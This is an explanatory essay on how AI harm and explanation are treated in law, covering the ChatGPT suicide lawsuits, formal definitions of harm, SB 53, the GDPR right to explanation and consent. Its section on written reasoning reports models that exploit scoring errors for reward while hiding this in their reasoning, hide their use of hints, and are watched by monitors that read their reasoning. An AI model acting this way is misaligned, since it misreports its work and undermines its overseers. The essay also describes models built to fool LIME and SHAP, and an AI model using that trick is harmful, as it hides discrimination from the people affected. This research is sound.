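OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, arguing that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI also cited more than 100 crisis prompts, risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is unsettled whether it also protects a company from claims about text that its own model generated.

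In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint handling, over the Raines' opposition, and paused the cases until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now has them. In July lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

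### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused damage that the law recognises. Causation requires that the damage would not have happened but for the breach. It also requires proximate cause, meaning a connection close enough to make liability fair. A benchmark of harmful outputs scores a model's replies to a list of prompts, and does not record whether anyone owed a duty, breached it or caused damage.

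Legal duty depends on the relationship between the parties and on what the defendant could foresee. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Most benchmark prompts include no details about the user, so a reply would get the same score whether the question came from a nurse preparing a leaflet or a child in crisis.

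A court decides whether a company breached its duty by asking what a reasonable company would have done, given the danger and the burden of preventing it. The benchmark gives no standard for judging whether a developer was careful or careless if its model gives a prohibited answer to one prompt in a hundred.

But-for causation is the hardest element in these cases. The Raines' lawyers would have to show what would probably have happened if OpenAI had acted differently, and the answer could depend on whether the chatbot had refused to discuss suicide or had alerted a parent. OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors suggests that the death might have happened anyway, but it does not defeat the claim by itself. Under the long-standing rule that defendants take their victims as they find them, someone who injures an unusually vulnerable person is still liable for the injury.

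Proximate cause raises a separate difficulty. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of responsibility, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. Benchmarks don't record what a user does after the model replies.

The same conversations can also lead to different legal injuries. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been confiding in ChatGPT, killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal (2026). A moderation log would show one user and one set of flags, but whether the chatbot contributed to the killing and whether it contributed to the suicide are separate questions,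 and OpenAI may have known more about one risk than the other.

The Raines also rely on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They must still prove that the defect caused damage. They may also have to show that ChatGPT is a product, because American courts disagree about whether software counts as one.

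The European Union has settled that last question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for property damage and for lost or corrupted data, with exclusions for professional use. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

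Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under the directive, although other laws may cover them. A safety benchmark might count a racist reply and a leaked address as harms but have no category for corrupted family photographs, even though only the photographs would clearly support a claim under the directive.

Benchmarks can be misleading even about the text a model produces. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's published results showed that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored perfectly on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time. When OpenAI later tested the model on conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. People in distress may talk to a chatbot for months, so the lower figure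 is more relevant, though it does not measure injury.

### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This accusation is closer to the FTC's test for deception than to negligence. States can generally sue over misleading claims without proving that a particular person was hurt, so the injuries in these complaints serve largely as evidence that ChatGPT was not as safe as OpenAI had said.

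The states can therefore use a much broader idea of harm than the Raines can. Bernard and Hendrix report allegations about suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but also about bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The complaints also object to the collection of children's data and cite the Hugging Face intrusion. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A user whose critical thinking had declined would have little chance of compensation in an ordinary negligence suit, and such a gradual effect would be hard to capture in a benchmark prompt.

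The word "safe" could cause misunderstanding in these cases. An engineer may call a model safe because it refuses nearly all of a set of dangerous requests, while a parent may take the word to mean that a child can use the product without being harmed. A court applying consumer law would ask how the parent was likely to understand it.

### Philosophical accounts of harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning things the person has a stake in, such as health or property. To decide what the criminal law may prohibit, Feinberg counted only setbacks that also wrong the person. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but the rival has not wronged the shopkeeper. On this account, a dangerous reply that nobody reads harms no one, even if a benchmark counts it as harmful.

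On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Like the but-for test, this account captures much of what compensation is for, but it can count too much as harm. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had handed them over, yet few people would say Batman had harmed him.

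The account can also miss obvious harms, because of a problem called preemption. Suppose a gunman kills someone, and a second gunman was waiting to shoot if the first did not. Let *A* be 1 if the first shoots, *B* be 1 if the second shoots, and *D* be 1 if the victim dies:

*B = 1 − A*

*D = max(A, B)*

The first gunman shoots, so *A* is 1, *B* is 0 and *D* is 1. If we change *A* to 0, *B* becomes 1 and the victim still dies. The victim is no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so under the simple account the first gunman did not harm them. No court would accept this as a defence. Judges have long made exceptions to the but-for test, for example when two fires merge and either would have burned down the house.

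### Two formal definitions

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson turned the comparative account into a quantity in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). One first chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment. A causal model, together with what actually happened, then gives the likely result for the same person under the default. With *U* for how well the person fares, the harm is any shortfall:

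*harm = max(0, U under the default − U in fact)*

If the default could have led to several results, the formula averages over them. Its value is never negative, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel out a harm to another. A system can then choose the action with the highest *expected U − λ × expected harm*, where *λ* sets how strongly it should avoid causing harm.

In a simplified version of their medical example, 50 of 100 patients would die untreated. Drug A saves 30 of those 50 and kills nobody. Drug B saves all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have lived.

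| | No treatment | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors among the 50 who would live untreated | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Survivors among the 50 who would die untreated | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Total survivors | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both drugs have an expected utility of 0.8. Drug B's expected harm is 0.2 because, of the 100 patients, it kills 20 who would otherwise have lived. With *λ* at 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.6, so the system prescribes drug A. That seems right, since a doctor would struggle to justify 20 avoidable killings when just as many patients survive on the other drug.

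But the choice of *λ* can have troubling results. If drug A is unavailable, giving no treatment scores 0.5 and drug B scores 0.8 − 0.2*λ*. When *λ* is above 1.5, the system withholds drug B, and 50 patients die instead of 20. Some people would accept this because they think killing is much worse than letting die, but the programmer who sets *λ* is making a moral choice on behalf of the patients.

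The default matters just as much. If drug B is already the standard treatment and a doctor switches to drug A, then by the same formula drug A harms the 20 patients it fails to save, because they would have survived on drug B.

A clinical trial could not distinguish these drugs, because 50% of patients would survive without treatment and 80% would survive with either drug. From those figures alone, for every 100 patients treated, a drug could have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 who would have lived without it. Researchers need a causal model, or evidence about which kinds of patient react badly, to narrow the range.

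In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern offered a rival definition with two main conditions. The person must end up below a default level of well-being, and the action must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. For causation they use an earlier definition by Halpern, which lets us change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. In the case of the two gunmen, we can keep *B* at 0 because the second gunman did not shoot. Changing *A* to 0 then saves the victim, so the first gunman caused the death and harmed the victim. If the default is that Robin has no golf clubs, Batman has not harmed him by keeping the clubs.

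In the drug example, suppose that survival is the default level of well-being. Drug B then harms the 20 patients it kills, as it does in Richens and colleagues' account. But if drug B was an available alternative, giving drug A also harms the 20 patients whom drug B would have saved, because choosing drug A caused them to die rather than live. The definition handles preemption better, but someone must still choose the default and decide which alternatives to consider.

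The preemption problem also applies to the ChatGPT cases. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous information that they would have found elsewhere, a simple comparison might attribute no harm to the chatbot. Beckers and colleagues' definition could attribute harm if the reply actually led to the injury. Flagged messages alone are not enough to apply either definition, because both require a causal model of how the conversation affected the user. No such model exists for a case like Adam Raine's.

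### Deaths and dollars in SB 53

California's SB 53 defines the most extreme harms numerically. It sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Fixed thresholds give developers a common planning target and make it harder for a company to argue that a disaster was not serious enough to count.

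Like any threshold, this one is arbitrary at the edges. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall short of both limits. A bigger limitation is that the act counts incidents separately. The 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases concern different people at different times, and no number of similar cases would add up to a catastrophe under the act. Even one conversation that led to 51 deaths might not qualify, because the act also requires one of its listed kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

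Large totals can also be weaker evidence of causation than they seem. The Raines' complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That is 30 times SB 53's threshold for deaths, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed. Some of the others who talked to it about suicide may have lived because of what it wrote.

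The act does include some causal conditions, including that the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several exclusions, among them risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion resembles the argument that someone could have found the information anyway. It may be reasonable for a law aimed at new dangers, but it could miss a model that makes public information much easier to use. The act also excludes falls in share value, so a stock-market panic does not count as a billion-dollar catastrophe.

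SB 53 was never meant to compensate individuals. A company could truthfully report that its model posed no catastrophic risk while facing dozens of wrongful-death suits, so "no catastrophic risk" does not mean "no serious harm".

### How the categories changed

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm category before Adam died. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "inappropriate content", including text that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. When mental health came up, the model was now supposed to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations, which still barred the model from encouraging or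 enabling it.

The plaintiffs read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The wording supports a narrower reading, since someone who admits to feeling suicidal is not necessarily promoting or depicting self-harm. A flat refusal is also probably not the safest reply to a person in crisis. The clinicians cited in the complaint recommended that ChatGPT say it is not human and refer the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line. The stronger criticism of the later rules is that an instruction to stay in the conversation could conflict with the need to stop giving dangerous answers.

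After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and a council of eight advisers on well-being. In October 2025 it added two categories to the standard safety tests for new models: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as delusions or mania. The lawsuits may have hastened these changes but were not the only cause. OpenAI had already claimed that GPT-5, released weeks before the Raines sued, made progress on sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and emotional reliance, as Fortune (2025) reported.

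The new categories come closer to what the families say went wrong, because a chatbot can foster dependence without writing anything prohibited. OpenAI still tests for them by grading the model's replies, so a better score shows that the replies have improved but doesn't show whether fewer users have become dependent. In late 2025, Character.AI, another chatbot company that bereaved families had sued, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Edelson PC calls OpenAI's early changes cosmetic and wants the company to verify users' ages.

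### A partly demonstrated failure

OpenAI used scores for text to help decide when to intervene. In an August 2025 post, it admitted that some content got past its safeguards because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", as quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Some of these errors would have occurred even if everyone had understood what the classifier measured. The drop from 100% to 73.5% is better evidence of a translation failure, because a perfect score on single prompts could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model was safe for someone who talked to it every day.

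The complaint does not establish who relied on that score, or that OpenAI would have delayed or changed GPT-4o if it had tested longer conversations first. No court has found that different safeguards would have saved Adam Raine, so the failure is only partly demonstrated. OpenAI's internal records could show what its staff thought the scores meant, if the plaintiffs obtain them and the cases reach trial.

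## Explanation: the GDPR's right and the methods built to satisfy it

If a company uses a computer to refuse someone a loan or a phone contract, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask the company about the decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Meanwhile, computer scientists developed methods for explaining a model's decisions, and some cited the disputed right as a reason for their work. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the right exists, but the explanations it requires differ from those the best-known methods produce.

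### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention explanations.

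Article 15 lets people find out what data a company holds about them. If the company makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they collect the data.

The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which lists safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot create a rule by itself.

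### Whether the right existed

Two years before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the regulation would "effectively create" such a right. They relied on Article 22's safeguards and on the phrase about meaningful information. They also proposed that an explanation should at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, showing, for example, which inputs mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. This was a sensible technical proposal, but the GDPR does not define an explanation that way.

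Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), disagreed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. A lender can describe how its scoring system works before anyone applies, but it can explain a particular refusal only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 generally apply before the decision, so they can require only a description of the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues thought it too required only a description.

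Wachter and colleagues also pointed to the drafting history. The European Parliament wanted to put a right to an explanation in what became Article 22, while the Council, which represents the member states, suggested putting it in a recital. The final text followed the Council, so its omission from Article 22 looked deliberate. But Wachter and colleagues accepted that courts might later interpret the article's "suitable measures" to include an explanation.

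According to a summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that this framed the question badly, because the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice. People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know why the company made it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more doubtful in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). They called the provisions a "strange mishmash" that could not firmly support a right to an explanation and that member states might interpret differently.

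The drafting history is good evidence that legislators decided against putting the right in Article 22. It is much weaker evidence of how informative an answer under Article 15 has to be, and the court eventually based its ruling on Article 15.

### From the law to machine-learning papers

Goodman and Flaxman presented the new law as an opportunity for computer scientists, and later papers often cited the right to explanation as a reason their methods were needed. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a guide to making algorithms transparent, states that the right "was written into" the GDPR, but the text it quotes for that right comes from recital 71. It also notes that legal scholars disagree about when the right applies and what counts as an explanation.

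The two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP, did not begin as responses to the GDPR. The LIME paper appeared in February 2016, before the EU had adopted the regulation, and argued that people need to know when to trust a model. The SHAP paper presented SHAP as a way to unify several earlier methods, including LIME. The law gave researchers another reason to use and develop these tools.

Counterfactual explanations are more closely connected to the GDPR. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed them with the computer scientist Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR required companies to explain individual decisions, but all three wanted companies to have a practical way to do so.

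### Feature attribution

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model has made its decision. An invented lender with a very simple scoring model can illustrate how they work:

*score = 500 + 4I − 30L − 20M − 40LM*

Here *I* is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, *L* is 1 if they missed a payment in the past year, and *M* is 1 if they moved house in that time. The last term subtracts another 40 points if they did both. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 590. Ana earns €30,000, missed a payment and moved house, so she scores 530 and the lender refuses her. A real model may have hundreds of inputs and no equation that a person could usefully read.

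LIME makes many altered copies of Ana's application and runs them through the model. It gives more weight to copies that are more like the original, then fits a simpler formula in which each input has one fixed effect. If copies that change both the missed payment and the move get almost no weight, LIME attributes a loss of 70 points to the missed payment and 60 to the move. If they get as much weight as the others, the figures fall to 50 and 40. Whoever runs LIME chooses how quickly the weight declines as copies differ more from the original.

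SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It compares Ana with a reference applicant, here one who earns €40,000, has missed no payments and has not moved. That applicant scores 660, so SHAP divides the 130-point gap between their scores. It replaces the reference applicant's details with Ana's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each detail's effect on the score.

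The lower income always subtracts 40 points. The missed payment subtracts 30 points if SHAP adds it before the move and 70 if it adds it afterwards, for an average of 50. The move subtracts 20 points if SHAP adds it before the missed payment and 60 if it adds it afterwards, for an average of 40. The three effects add up to 130. Analysts often average over many reference applicants, and they often use approximations because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of factors.

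### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find one by looking for altered data *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)*

The applicant's real data are *x*, the altered data are *x′*, the model's output for them is *f(x′)*, and the output the applicant wanted is *y*. The function *d* measures how much the data have changed. The program increases *λ* until *f(x′)* is close enough to *y*.

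Any one of three changes would have been enough for Ana. She would have scored 600 without the missed payment, 590 if she had not moved, and 590 with an income of €45,000. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the lender compares a missed payment with a house move or an extra €15,000 of income.

These counterfactuals are simpler than those in a causal model because they change the scoring model's inputs without accounting for what else would change in the applicant's life. For example, a better-paid job might require the applicant to move house, which could lower their score.

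### Disagreement and manipulation

Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared several attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements and tended to settle them by personal preference or rules of thumb.

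A company can also design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial data. They trained a program to recognise that data and send it to a classifier that used an irrelevant feature, while another classifier judged real people by race. LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless classifier, so their explanations could hide the role of race in the real decisions. The attack was more reliable against LIME than SHAP.

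A lender may not need to cheat to leave a factor out of its explanation. Suppose Ana's lender compares her with an applicant who scores 640, earns €40,000 and has missed no payments, but has also recently moved. SHAP now attributes 70 points to Ana's missed payment, 40 to her income and none to her move. These figures are correct for that comparison. But if recent immigrants move house more often than other applicants, leaving out the move could hide a possible case of discrimination.

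*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, generalises this argument. In an adversarial context, the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. The company wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that no single explanation is the true one, even within the limited information the model has. The company can therefore usually find one that suits it among many defensible explanations, without attacking any particular explanation method.

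The methods are still useful to an engineer looking for errors in their own model, who has no reason to choose a flattering explanation and can compare several. A regulator could reduce a company's freedom to choose an explanation by specifying the method and the reference group. But a rejected applicant normally gets one explanation from the company that rejected them and has no access to the model.

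### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an independent adviser to the court, reports that when CK asked for information about the assessment, the information she received gave her a particularly high credit rating, even though the profile behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month.

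Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it calculated her score from certain social and demographic data, weighted equally, according to extracts from the judgment published by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had not given her meaningful information or adequately explained why it couldn't. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but concluded that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged the city in another court, which asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

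That court had appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula and an account of how the company converted her data into the values in it. The expert also wanted details of at least 25 comparable people scored by the same rule, so CK could check whether the company's account was true.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

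The court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that Article 15 is meant to give people the information they need to express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows. Selbst and Powles had connected the two articles in much the same way. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

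Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its algorithm was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that makes this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if disclosure would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

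The ruling covers credit agencies as well as the businesses that use their scores. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU had held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Without that holding, a credit agency could say it had decided nothing, while the phone company could say it did not know how the score worked.

Scholars disagree about whether the judgment helps people in CK's position. In *Right to explanation*, the legal scholar Radtke considers counterfactuals an adequate way to explain opaque models and thinks the court has ended the debate over the right for now. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) are less satisfied in *Explaining credit scores*. They point out that an expert could use a formula to check the company's account and help an applicant challenge it, even if the applicant could not read the formula. A company that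 chooses its own counterfactuals can pick the most flattering ones, and an outsider without access to the model will struggle to notice. Langenbucher and Bauer would have a neutral body inspect the model and produce standard explanations. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article by other scholars about the ruling, calls it a "pyrrhic victory" because it excludes detailed technical information and adds a burdensome procedure for weighing interests.

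Langenbucher and Bauer's objection is especially strong here because CK had already received an account that contradicted the decision. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. A court or regulator can demand the underlying information and check it, but an applicant who receives a plausible explanation may never think to ask them to.

### One refusal in three forms

The table gives Ana's refusal in the form each approach would produce. The last row illustrates what the CJEU seems to require.

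| Kind of explanation | What Ana would learn |
|---|---|
| Attribution (SHAP) | Compared with an applicant who scored 660, she lost 50 points for the missed payment, 40 for the move and 40 for her income. |
| Counterfactual | The lender would have approved her if she had not missed a payment. |
| The court's kind | The lender used her income, her payment record and the date of her last move. A higher income raises the score. A missed payment or a recent move lowers it, and having both lowers it further. She scored 530 and needed 590. Without the missed payment she would have scored 600, and without the move 590. |

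The attribution lists every input, but Ana can't learn from it what score she needed or whether correcting one fact would have changed the result. The counterfactual shows her that correcting her payment record would be enough, which helps if the record is wrong. But she wouldn't learn from it that the lender counted the move against her, so she couldn't object to that. The court suggested counterfactuals as one way to make an explanation clear, but a company that sent only the sentence in the second row would probably not have told Ana which of her data it used.

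### Contrastive explanations

Philosophers have long argued that an explanation answers a particular question. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton argued that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Jones's untreated syphilis can explain why he developed paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, did not, but it can't explain why Jones developed paresis and Doe, who also had untreated syphilis, did not.

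Ana's case works the same way. Suppose the lender approved her brother, who earns the same and has also just moved, but has missed no payments. It refused her and not him because she missed a payment. If it also approved a colleague who earns the same and missed a payment but has not moved, it refused her and not the colleague because she moved. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions.

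Tim Miller drew on this work and on research in psychology for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He found that people usually ask for contrastive explanations, expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list, and adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows. He criticised AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

SHAP compares Ana with a reference applicant, but the lender chooses that applicant and Ana may not know who it is. A counterfactual explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, although the lender still chooses which counterfactual to give. The CJEU's emphasis on contesting a decision suggests that the most useful contrast lets the person dispute a fact or object to a rule. Companies could partly provide this by letting applicants change their own details and see the new score.

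### Written reasoning by language models

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which seems to avoid the difficulties of attribution scores. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions the change's influence on its answer.

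*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a scoring error. The models learned to exploit the error almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

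In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these unfaithful answers was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in the test with planted hints and almost perfectly faithful in this one, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the test.

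How often a model's reasoning reveals that it used a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to use. When METR repeated the hint experiments in August 2025 with hints that models could use only by working through several steps, the reasoning almost always revealed that they had used the hint. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published that December, found that monitors which read a model's reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than monitors which saw only its actions and answers. Reasoning can therefore be useful evidence even if it leaves out some of what influenced an answer.

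The evidence from the 2026 intrusions is also mixed. Some of the Hugging Face agents wrote openly that their authority was doubtful, but Mythos 5's reasoning rarely mentioned the evidence that its targets were real.

If a bank used a language model to assess loans, the model could easily write Ana a clear letter about her missed payment. But the CJEU requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and a clear letter is not enough to show how the model actually reached its decision. The bank would need to change the payment record, rerun the application and see whether the decision changed, then do the same with her address.

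### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

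The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Radtke thinks the CJEU's reading of the GDPR therefore leaves Article 86 little to add, except on the AI system's role. But Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It could help someone refused a loan by a bank employee who considered an AI system's score but did not rely on it heavily enough for the *SCHUFA* ruling to apply.

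It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have taken effect on time. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until they apply.

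The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier for companies to rely on a contract when they automate a decision, and would let them refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

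The limit on access requests could matter more for explanations than the change to Article 22, because the CJEU based the right to an explanation on Article 15. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by the German news site netzpolitik.org in November 2026 on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*, concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Until the amendments become law, people can rely on Article 15 as the court interpreted it.

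### Who relied on the wrong meaning

Some machine-learning researchers misread the law. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* presented words from a non-binding recital as the text of a right. The translation failure is only partly demonstrated, though, because the mistake's effect is hard to establish. The CJEU later found a similar right in Article 15, and researchers had other reasons to develop the methods.

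Vienna's refusal to enforce the 2019 decision had a clearer effect on CK, who had to go back to court. The city accepted an account that would be hard to defend under the CJEU's ruling. But nothing on record indicates that the city borrowed a technical definition of explanation, so its decision may have been an ordinary legal mistake. A company could also send applicants SHAP scores or a single counterfactual and believe it has complied, but this is still only a risk, since no court or regulator is known to have ruled on such a case.

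## Consent: an experiment on Reddit, a face dataset and a shopping agent

Consent can permit some automated decisions under the GDPR, and it also matters when developers train and test AI on other people's words, faces and accounts. Researchers in Zurich had an ethics committee's approval to test persuasive chatbots on Reddit users. IBM measured faces in photographs that their owners had licensed for reuse. Perplexity's shopping agent used Amazon with its customers' permission. In each case someone had agreed, but someone else who had a claim to be asked either wasn't asked or had refused.

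### What makes consent valid

The standard account of consent in research ethics comes from the Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979. Participants must receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree voluntarily, without pressure or improper reward. US rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise. Where appropriate, the researchers should tell participants about the study afterwards.

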